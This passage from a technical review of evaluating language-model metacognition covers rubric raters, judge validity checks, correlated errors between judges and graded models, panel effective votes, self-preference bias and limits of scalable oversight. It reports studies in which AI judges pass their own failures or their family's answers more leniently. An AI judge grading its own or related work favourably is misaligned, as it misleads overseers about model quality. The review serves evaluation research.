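The four criteria also don't count embellishment. Opus described one injected thought as "overly intense", which nobody could verify. A rater who was asked how introspective a response seemed might have given credit for that description.

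Control trials provide some evidence that Sonnet's verdicts are sound. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one, so Sonnet evidently didn't mistake plain denials for detections. But control trials don't test how Sonnet judges near misses. When "secrecy" was injected, Opus reported a thought about "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy", and Sonnet had to decide whether that was close enough to count as a match.

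Such decisions matter when successes are rare. If the true rate were 15% and the rater wrongly passed 5% of the failures, the measured rate would be 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 19%. An evaluator could estimate how often the rater makes this mistake by having people grade a sample of transcripts that includes many late detections and loosely related concepts. Better grading wouldn't settle the separate dispute over whether a genuine success shows awareness of tampering.

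### Scoring metacognition with a rubric

Raters have more freedom when they score the quality of a model's reasoning about itself. *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tested how 35 models revise their views when others disagree. The 130 cases cover medical diagnosis, troubleshooting, code review, system design and statistics, and 100 have no single right answer by design.

A model first analyses a case alone and states its confidence in five claims. It then reviews its analysis by answering three questions, including what the strongest argument is against the claim it is most confident in. Finally, it sees eight anonymous analyses by other models and a summary of the majority view, and revises its analysis again.

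About three quarters of the main score comes from fixed rules, such as one that checks whether the model's confidence changed most on the claims that divided the other analysts. The rest comes from rater models, which read the tested model's responses and rate qualities such as whether it restates opposing views fairly and admits flaws in its own reasoning. Each of these ratings is the median from three raters of different model families, none from the tested model's own family. A second overall score covers monitoring, control, evaluation and self-regulation, and is based entirely on the raters' scores for ten such qualities.

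The rules also rely on models' judgments. Three other models judged whether the majority was right, which determined whether a model should have moved towards it. Their judgments led the researchers to reverse the scoring of 43 claims.

Members of the team checked some of the raters' output by hand, but most of the published statistics describe how the scores relate to one another. Those statistics can't show whether the raters correctly identified good metacognition.

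### When fluency passes for self-knowledge

The raters' ten scores mostly rose and fell together. A single factor accounted for 80% of the variation between models, and Abtahi and colleagues interpret it as general skill at articulating reasoning. Because a rater sees only text, a model that writes "I gave too much weight to the first symptom and have corrected for it" may get credit for admitting an error even if its confidence hasn't changed.

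GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-4.1 on the part of the test that depends mainly on raters (70.6 against 66.8), but lower on the part that uses only rules to assess how models update their confidence (53.7 against 57.2). Of the 35 models, it ranked fifth on the score based entirely on raters and 13th on the main score.

The common factor might also be real metacognitive ability, since a model that is good at noticing its errors may also be good at correcting them. The scores alone can't distinguish that ability from fluent writing.

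Abtahi and colleagues try to remove the factor by *ipsative scoring*, which compares each ability with the model's own average. For every response, they subtract the mean of the ten scores from each score, then average the results for each ability. GPT-5.4 scores 6.3 points above its own average on control but only 0.2 above it on monitoring. The subtraction removes any points a model gains on every score for writing well. It also removes any real advantage a model has across all the abilities, so these scores describe a model's profile but can't be used to rank models.

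After this adjustment, the average correlation between the four abilities fell from 0.88 to −0.32. The researchers take this as confirmation that the common factor had hidden real specialisation, although they note that a negative correlation is expected by construction. In fact the arithmetic accounts for nearly all of it. Four scores that must sum to zero, with equal variances v and equal covariances c, satisfy

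4v + 12c = 0

so the correlation c/v is −1/3. (The sum is only approximately zero here, because the researchers subtract the mean of the ten qualities rather than of the four abilities.) Random scores would have given about the same result.

The main finding from the adjusted scores, that evaluation was the weakest ability of all 35 models, has a similar problem. If the raters mark evaluation more severely than the other abilities, every model will seem weak at it. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the unadjusted scores. Five models had a lower unadjusted score on another ability, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 78.3 for evaluation and 74.5 for self-regulation. Subtracting the same number from all four abilities shouldn't change their order. The way the researchers trimmed extreme results might explain some of these reversals.

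One of the ten qualities, how far a model relied on arguments rather than on the number of supporters, has better support because it predicted behaviour in a different test. In that test, the researchers inverted the confidence figures for the majority view and left the analysts' arguments unchanged. Ratings of this quality strongly predicted how a model's score changed (a rank correlation of −0.82 across 11 models). None of the other nine qualities predicted this reliably.

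### Checking what a rater responds to

A score has *construct validity* if it measures the thing it is named after. Evaluators usually check for this by comparing a judge model's ratings with people's, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* warns that human ratings may be a poor standard. The people may have had vague instructions, and the model may have had different ones. For example, several studies tested judge models against the same human ratings of summaries, but gave the models different scales and different definitions of "fluency", or no definition. The paper also cites evidence that judge models confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. If people and judge models both prefer polished self-assessments, their ratings will agree closely without measuring self-knowledge.

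Consistency between the items of a rubric is even weaker evidence. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Haiku credited answers with 10.4% of the items they lacked, while missing only 0.1% of those they contained. Yet a standard measure of internal consistency was almost the same for Haiku's verdicts (0.5223) as for error-free verdicts (0.5231).

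A more informative check is to edit the text and see whether the verdict changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define two quantities, which we can call stability and responsiveness:

stability = share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged

responsiveness = share of meaningful edits that change the verdict

An evaluator needs both stability and responsiveness, because a judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly stable but unresponsive, and one that changes its verdict after every edit is responsive but unstable.

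Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and tested how the judges responded to two kinds of edit. Harmless edits changed the formatting, tone or word order. Meaningful edits made the claim broader or stronger, for instance by deleting "may". The researchers converted each judge's numerical scores into verdicts, using a cutoff that kept the judge's stability under harmless edits at 0.90 or more. Stability averaged 0.945, but responsiveness to meaningful edits averaged only 0.319, ranging from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

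Removing a hedge changed the judges' verdict only 21% of the time, the lowest rate for any meaningful edit. This is worrying for tests of metacognition, where the hedge is often the whole self-assessment. But these judges were assessing claims against evidence, while the raters in the faithful-calibration studies rated how decisive a statement was. The good agreement that Gani and colleagues found suggests models notice hedges much better when asked about them directly.

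Three human annotators, rather than a model, decided which edits were meaningful by comparing the versions without knowing which was the original. Some edits were supposed to lengthen sentences harmlessly, but the model that wrote them had added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim sound more certain. For 67% of the padded sentences in the first batch, most annotators thought the two versions made different claims. Filtering out such phrases reduced this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed too often about edits that added length, so the researchers excluded those edits.

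### Why long rubrics can make raters lenient

A rater may also apply the same criterion differently depending on what else is in the rubric. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judge models assess 500 conversations against 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its models. For each conversation, the judges applied all the rules together and also applied each rule in a separate call.

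For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the violation rate differed significantly between giving the judge one rule at a time and giving it the whole list. The judge almost always found fewer violations with the whole list. "Express uncertainty" was among the rules that every judge applied more leniently with the whole list. In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violations when given the whole list.

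Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent if its verdict on a whole list of rules differs from the one implied by its verdicts on each rule, where breaking one rule counts as breaking the list. Judges were inconsistent in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules, rising to 40–80% with all 57.

Some of that rise may come from false alarms in the separate calls. If each call had an independent 2% chance of wrongly finding a violation, 57 calls would produce at least one false alarm in 68% of conversations (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). The results for individual rules don't accumulate false alarms this way, so the leniency is real, but they don't establish which verdict was right. The researchers mention a study by Pan and colleagues in which separate calls gave better results.

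Telling judges to go through the rules one by one reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two. Training one judge, Gemma 4 31B, to match its own separate verdicts reduced its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to state which took priority also helped.

These judges gave verdicts of "yes", "no" or "unsure" on rules, so numerical ratings may not shift in the same way. Still, an evaluator with a long rubric should rate each quality in a separate call, or at least compare the two methods on a sample. Separate calls are expensive, since rating 1,000 self-assessments on ten qualities takes 10,000 calls instead of 1,000. Adding items to a rubric may also change the scores on the old items, which would make results from before and after the change not comparable.

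### A worked validation

Suppose an evaluator wants a rater to decide whether a model correctly identifies the weakest step in its own solution to a maths problem. The rater sees the problem, the solution and a note from a human marker about where the mistake is. (Unlike a rater that only has to say how confident a reply sounds, it needs this information, because it has to judge whether the self-assessment is accurate.)

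In one solution, the model dropped a minus sign in step 3. Its self-assessment is "I'm least sure of step 3, where I may have lost a minus sign." The evaluator writes two variants:

- *Different accuracy, same style*: "I'm least sure of step 2, where I may have lost a minus sign."
- *Different style, same accuracy*: "If anything is wrong here, it's probably step 3, where a minus sign may have gone missing."

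The evaluator does this for 100 solutions, and people who don't know which version is the original confirm that each edit changes only what it should. The rater then classifies each self-assessment as accurate or inaccurate, in a separate call for each version. A change of verdict on an accuracy pair should count only if the rater accepts the accurate version and rejects the other. The table lists the four possible results, using Chen and colleagues' names for them.

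| Outcome | Verdict unchanged on style pairs | Verdict correctly changed on accuracy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95% | 90% |
| Insensitive | 95% | 30% |
| Unstable | 50% | 90% |
| Invalid | 50% | 25% |

A *valid* rater can be used on self-assessments like these. With 100 pairs, the 90% figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. The evaluator should also check the results for each kind of edit, because a good average could hide a failure to detect one kind, such as a missing hedge.

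An *insensitive* rater looks reliable but hides differences between models. Suppose it accepts 95% of accurate self-assessments and 65% of inaccurate ones. A model that finds its weakest step 80% of the time would score 89%, and one that finds it 40% of the time would score 77%, which shrinks a 40-point gap to 12. Running the rater again would give the same result, so the evaluator should change the question. The rater could report only which step the self-assessment names, and a program could compare that with the marker's note.

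If the rater is *unstable*, the evaluator should check which way its verdicts change on the style pairs. If they change in both directions about equally often, averaging over several wordings of the prompt may help. Averaging won't help if the rater usually favors the more polished version, because a model could still raise its score by writing better.

The *invalid* rater in the table does no better than chance. Random verdicts would be the same for both versions in half of the style pairs, and would accept the accurate version and reject the other in a quarter of the accuracy pairs. The evaluator should replace this rater or have people rate the self-assessments.

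## When the judge and the judged share the same errors

Checking a grader by hand takes time, so an evaluator may want another model to do it. Suppose the small model is confident that a treaty was signed in Lisbon, and a grader model without an answer key marks "Lisbon" correct. The evaluator then records an accurate self-assessment, but the only evidence that the answer is right is the grader's mark. If the evaluator trusts the grader because a third model agreed with its marks, the justification is circular, because each model's judgment is supported only by another model's judgment and nobody has checked where the treaty was signed.

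Agreement between the judge and the model it tests is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, they would rarely both say "Lisbon" about a treaty signed in Rome, so their agreement would be good evidence. If both learned the same false claim from the same web pages, their agreement is very weak evidence.

Graders can share the tested model's errors when they mark from their own knowledge, but an answer key removes most of this problem. Raters are more likely to be affected, because there is rarely a key for how confident a hedge sounds or how insightful an explanation is. Prediction contests mostly avoid the problem because they are scored against the tested model's recorded behaviour, although their results can still be misleading when both models find the same questions difficult. Contests to predict whether answers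 are correct remain vulnerable, because those answers have to be marked.

### Can a better judge break the circle?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that it can't. They mainly discuss AI agents that use other language models as tools. An agent might propose an action and consult a "risk expert" that is really a second language model. If the software records the reply as an observation, alongside database results, the proposal looks better supported even though nobody has observed anything new. They call this *semantic laundering*.

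On their definition, a claim has warrant if admissible inferences link it to observations. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule that someone has validated externally, such as a mathematical derivation. They then make three assumptions about the system:

1. It treats the agent's claims and the outputs of tools as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
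3. Claims generated by language models can influence whether the system asserts a claim, qualifies it or declines to make it.

When one model makes a claim and a second model comments on it, the comment counts as an observation (assumption 2) and helps decide the claim's status (assumption 3). A generated claim has then gained status from another generated claim. This argument does not depend on how good the second model is, and Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that a stronger judge cannot remove the circularity.

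The argument depends heavily on assumption 2, which describes a badly designed system. Romanchuk and Bondar agree that a system can avoid the problem by separating tools that observe the world, such as sensors and database queries, from tools that generate claims. The step from "of the same kind" to "circular" is also doubtful. Two witnesses to a car crash both give testimony, but the second can still support the first if they saw the crash separately, because the support depends on how each came to believe what they report.

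A judge that people have checked on known answers is a harder case for the thesis, because its verdicts are clearly evidence even though a language model produces them. The grader in the earlier example passed 95% of correct answers and failed 85% of wrong ones, and an evaluator could learn those rates by marking a sample by hand. Before grading, each of the small model's answers has a 60% chance of being correct. A pass raises that to 90% (570 of every 630 passes), and a fail lowers it to 8% (30 of every 370 fails).

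Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that the human marks are the real observations and the grader only extends them to new answers. That seems right, but then a more accurate grader does help, because it extends the same marks more reliably. Similarly, people trust a thermometer because somebody has checked it at known temperatures.

The thesis still holds for questions whose answers people can't check. If people can verify only the easier questions, the 90% figure applies only to those. For the harder ones, the evaluator has to assume that the grader errs about as often as it does on the easier ones, and can't test that assumption by checking whether models agree.

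### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

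Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since tempting wrong options attract people too, but a grader that shares a model's error will still mark the wrong answer correct.

In the earlier example, the small model got 600 of 1,000 questions right and the reference model got 700. Both were right on 550 and both were wrong on 250. Suppose the questions had four options and the evaluator used the reference model's answers as the key. If the two models chose the same wrong option on 60% of the 250 questions they both missed, the evaluator would mark 150 wrong answers correct, and the small model would score 70% (550 + 150) instead of 60%. If they chose their wrong options at random, they would match on about a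 third of the 250, and the small model would score about 63%.

Kim and colleagues found that when they used models' answers as the key, each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. It underestimated stronger models because it could not credit their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They measured similarity by how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

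similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the four-option example, the two models give the same answer to 70% of the questions. Independent models with the same accuracies would agree on 46%, so the similarity is 0.24 / 0.54 = 0.44. (Goel and colleagues use the probabilities that models give to every option, not just their top choice.)

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Models more similar to the judge scored higher, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation comes from accuracy, because good models resemble good judges. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same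 family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Using a stronger judge may therefore not solve the problem of shared errors.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Correlated errors also reduce the value of a panel. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same information:

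effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel overall, but nine independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong.

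Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran a similar test with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Errors were about as correlated across companies as among three Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of strong and weak models was only 0.07.

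| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |

A panel equivalent to more independent judges isn't necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. Three leading models alone were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges but were right 93.3% of the time.

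The effective number matters more for judging how certain a result is. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of responses. For one category of questions, the result was significant in 79% of the samples when each of the ten small judges' votes counted as separate evidence, but in only 52% when each pair counted once.

These correlations depend on the labels that define an error. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same mistake. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and three judges each independently make genuine errors on another 4% of items. Their measured accuracy would be about 92%, like that of the leading models, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation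 among the small models, but those models made so many genuine errors that a few wrong labels would have little effect. Kohli's labels may have a similar problem, because people disagreed widely on many of the items and a minority reading isn't always a mistake.

Forecasting avoids the problem of faulty labels, because forecasts are scored against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical for human forecasters. However, a surprising event makes every well-informed forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of that correlation doesn't come from shared flaws.

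### Judges that favour their own answers

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied how models grade their own work on tasks where a program could check the result, such as whether code passed a test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

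On coding problems, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8. On simple instructions, such as "use no commas", most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were clearly above 1. A majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference on these instructions but didn't eliminate it.

Without a program to supply the truth, an evaluator can hold the answer fixed and compare judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer they calculated

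self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Answer quality can't explain this gap, because the judges were ranking the same answers. One model might be right about its own answer and the others wrong, but that can't be true of all eight. The gap shrank slightly when the judges were told which model wrote each answer, so it didn't depend on their knowing this.

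Judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four open-weight families, and no judge marked its own answers. Comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers showed an average bias of 6.7 points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. A simpler measure, how much a judge prefers its family's answers to other families' answers, made Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, but mostly because Qwen's answers were better. Judges found text from their own family more predictable, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

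Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that most measured self-preference comes from models favoring answers because they are their own. A model that gets a question wrong is often unsure how to judge answers to it, and may vote for a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how the judge's preference changed. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being the better one, which was 7.6 points less than it gave to other models' wrong answers, so its apparent bias was not a preference for its own work. Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, this control explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

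Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections rather than written text, and also found no self-preference when the source was hidden. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of its actual source.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether a judge treats its own mistakes more leniently than similar mistakes by others. An evaluator who needs correct marks simply cares how many mistakes the judge passes. Even without favouritism, a model that misunderstood a problem when solving it will probably misunderstand it again when marking the solution. The mistakes it passes are likely to be ones it was confident about, which inflates the AUROC. Hiding the author's name removes the labelling effect that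 Chae and colleagues found, but doesn't correct the judge's misunderstanding of the problem.

### What peer scores show

If self-marking is unreliable, a model's peers might mark its answers better. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents-as-Peers*, using a method also known as PeerRank. Twelve models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10, with names hidden and the order shuffled. A model's peer score is the average of the scores the other 11 gave it.

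To check whether these scores reflect accuracy, the researchers also ran the method on two existing tests with known answers. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.90 for the scores models received from their peers and 0.54 for the scores they gave themselves. On 611 school maths problems, the correlation for peer scores was 0.87.

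This is good evidence that a panel of models can rank other models on questions like these. It also counts against Romanchuk and Bondar's strong thesis, because the judges were language models and their scores matched an independent key.

The gap between 0.90 and 0.54 is weaker evidence that models know themselves less well than their peers do. With only 12 models, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.85. The comparison also favours the peers. Each peer score is an average over 11 judges, and any two models share almost all of their judges, so a strict or lenient judge affects all models about equally. Each self-score comes from a different judge, so it also reflects how lenient that judge is. On the generated questions, lower-scoring models tended to give others higher marks, and a weak model that gives everyone high marks will also give itself one. Subtracting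 each model's average mark for its peers from its self-score would make the comparison fairer.

The correlations also concern each model's average, not individual answers. A panel could rank 12 models perfectly and still accept the same hard-to-spot mistakes from all of them.

The questions the models wrote themselves had no answer key, so one of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand. Across 540 answers, these scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the peer scores. The correlation is hard to interpret because one person's marks are noisy and about 90% of the answers were good, which leaves little variation to predict. The hand check also found 11 answers that accepted a false premise about a conference. Each question had 12 answers, so nearly all the models probably made the same mistake, and the same models judged the answers. Margalit and colleagues accept that agreement between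 judges is evidence of reliability, not correctness.

### Breaking the circle with outside evidence

The most direct remedy is to mix questions with known answers into the test and measure the grader's errors on them. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this for each pair of judge and tested model, since a judge that is accurate about one model may share another's mistakes. The most useful items are those the tested model got wrong, because only they can expose an error that the grader shares. However, questions with known answers may be easier than the rest, or may have appeared in the models' training data. Questions about future events avoid the second problem, but the evaluator has to wait for the answers.

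An evaluator who has no natural mistakes to test with can *plant errors* by altering correct answers. The altered answers are certain to be wrong, but they may be much easier to catch than errors the grader shares with the model it grades. In the four-option example, suppose the evaluator replaces the small model's 600 correct answers with random wrong ones. The reference model knows the answer to 550 of these questions and catches every change. On the other 50, it misses about a third, so it catches 97% of the planted errors overall. But it catches only 62.5% of the small model's real mistakes (250 of 400), because it makes the other 150 itself. A grader that catches nearly all planted errors may therefore still miss many real ones, though missing planted errors does show that a grader is bad.

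*Human labels* avoid the circularity if people can tell what is right. They work well for short factual answers but less well for judgments of quality. Awuni and colleagues recruited three researchers to compare pairs of answers, excluded one under preset quality criteria, and found that the other two agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, a kappa of 0.48. Keeping only the agreed pairs gives cleaner labels but removes the difficult cases, where raters most need checking.

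Judges from unrelated families help somewhat, though the evidence is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but it was more accurate than any single judge. In Kohli's study, the best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on two. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from switching companies among leading models. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not a reliable way to avoid shared errors, and it is better to measure the overlap on questions with known answers. A weaker judge may share fewer errors with the tested model, but it also makes more of its own.

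### Games that need no judge

The remaining option is to design the test so that no model's opinion enters the score. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) borrows this approach from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the *Delegate Game*, a model sees 50 questions with feedback on how a teammate did. It then gets new questions and tries to maximise the team's score by answering each one or passing it to the teammate.

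The small model could do well at this. Its confident answers are right 80% of the time and its unsure ones 30%. Suppose the teammate gets 60% of questions right, whether or not the small model is confident about them. If the small model answers the 600 questions it is confident about and passes on the other 400, the team gets 480 + 240 = 720 right. Either player alone would get 600. The team gets 120 more only because the small model passes on the questions it is more likely to get wrong.

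A model with an excellent teammate can earn a high team score by passing every question on, so the score isn't a pure measure of metacognition. Ackerman tested whether a model tended to answer the questions it had got right in an earlier session. A model could also do this by noticing which questions look hard, so the analysis controlled for topic, question length and similar cues. Where the model's output probabilities were available, the analysis also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

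Many of the 17 models and settings tested still showed some metacognitive ability after these controls, and newer models generally showed more. But the partial correlation between answering and being right never exceeded 0.3, where 1 is perfect, partly because being right is a noisy measure of confidence. When Ackerman used the spread of the model's output probabilities instead, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

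Models also used misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models were generally too reluctant to delegate, and some models kept answering even when the teammate had a perfect record. A low score can therefore reflect a habit of answering rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's accuracy above that of the better player. It gained 5.4 points on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and 8.6 on SimpleQA, which has factual questions. The smaller GPQA gain didn't depend on judges, because the test is multiple choice and a program can compare the chosen letter with the key. SimpleQA needs short written answers. When an answer didn't match the reference exactly, Ackerman had three models from other companies mark it and dropped the cases where they disagreed.

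Even the multiple-choice version needs a key that somebody got right. Ackerman's other test, the *Second Chance Game*, can do without one. A model sees a question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. The prompt tells it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. With multiple-choice questions, the evaluator only has to check whether the letter changed. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman subtracted the rate of change under a neutral prompt, which told the model that its response had been lost:

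score = (change rate − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

A model that always correctly predicted its earlier answer would score 1. The best models scored about 0.5. Some of them may have changed their answers without predicting the earlier ones, by picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. Ackerman could rule out such strategies on both multiple-choice sets only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

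## When no stronger model exists or the reference model changes

The best public models may have no stronger model to serve as their reference. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable led on an index of benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis at its maximum reasoning setting, but at a lower setting the two tied at 62. OpenAI's own figures, which IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), put Astra 5.5 points ahead on a test of professional work, although Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. Their predecessors had also tied on the index in September, at 53 points each (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

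Small gaps on capabilities indexes are weak evidence that one model is stronger than another. The research group Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals with its index. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 2.4 points higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their intervals overlap.

If the reference model is only as strong as the tested model, how much that matters depends on what the reference model does. A grader with a checked answer key or a rater that only interprets hedges doesn't have to be stronger. Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection does require a stronger outsider, so it can't be applied as written to the strongest model. An evaluator can still hold a prediction contest between two equally strong models and swap their roles. Equal strength causes the most trouble for a grader without an answer key, because it must use its own knowledge to mark a model that knows at least as much.

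### When the judge knows less than the models it marks

Suppose an older model answers 800 of 1,000 two-choice questions correctly, and an evaluator uses its answers as the key for two newer models. Both newer models get the same 800 right. Of the other 200, model A gets 100 right and model B gets 150. Model A scores 900 against this key, because it agrees with the older model on the 800 questions they both get right and the 100 they both get wrong. Model B scores only 850, even though it answers more questions correctly than model A.

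Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens on two-choice questions if the newer models get everything right that the older one does. In practice, newer models get some of those questions wrong. When they used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, as the answer key for ten leading models, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

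Even a judge that grades 95% of a model's answers correctly can misstate the model's accuracy by up to 5 points in either direction. If it overstates one model's accuracy and understates another's, the evaluator can trust their order only when their true scores differ by more than 10 points.

### Why a judge that is no better saves at most half the labels

An evaluator can remove this bias by having people mark a random sample of the answers while the judge marks all of them. The standard estimate is

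accuracy = human average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the hand-marked sample)

If the judge passes a larger share of answers in the sample than it does overall, the sample probably contains too many correct answers, so the formula lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's marks correlate with the human marks. If they don't correlate at all, λ is zero and the estimate is the average of the human marks.

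Dorner and colleagues calculate how many human labels this saves. Let ρ be the correlation between human and judge marks on the same answers. Even with unlimited free marks from the judge,

labels needed with the judge ≥ (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without it

They prove that no other unbiased method can do better if it treats the judge as a black box and the human labels come from a random sample. They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge marks at least half of the answers correctly but is no more accurate at marking than the tested model is at answering. Such a judge can therefore save at most half of the labels.

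A strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge that makes as many can't locate them precisely. Suppose a new model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly. The judge makes 100 errors, and how useful it is to the evaluator depends on what kind of errors they are. The table gives the number of human labels needed with the judge to match the precision of 1,000 human labels without it.

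| The judge's 100 errors | What the judge fails | ρ² | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are correct answers that it fails | All 100 mistakes and 100 correct answers | 0.44 | 556 |
| Half are correct answers that it fails, half are mistakes that it passes | 50 mistakes and 50 correct answers | 0.20 | 802 |
| All are mistakes that it passes | Nothing | 0 | 1,000 |

Even in the best case, half of the answers the judge marks wrong are correct. If the tested model and the judge improved at the same rate, the number of labels in the best case would approach 500 but never fall below it.

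A judge that is clearly better at marking than the tested model is at answering can save more human labels. The grader in the running example makes 90 errors on the small model's 1,000 answers, while the small model makes 400. This gives a ρ² of 0.66, so about 340 human labels would replace 1,000. In general, if the judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the tested model, the evaluator needs at least ε/2 times the original number of labels. For this grader, that lower limit is 11%, well below the 34% needed here.

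When Dorner and colleagues used leading models' answers as the key for MMLU, they saved more than half of the labels only for Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than the judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, they saved less than half even for Llama 3 70B, which is weaker than GPT-4. Using the judge's probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks helped somewhat, but not enough to save more than half of the labels for models as good as the judge.

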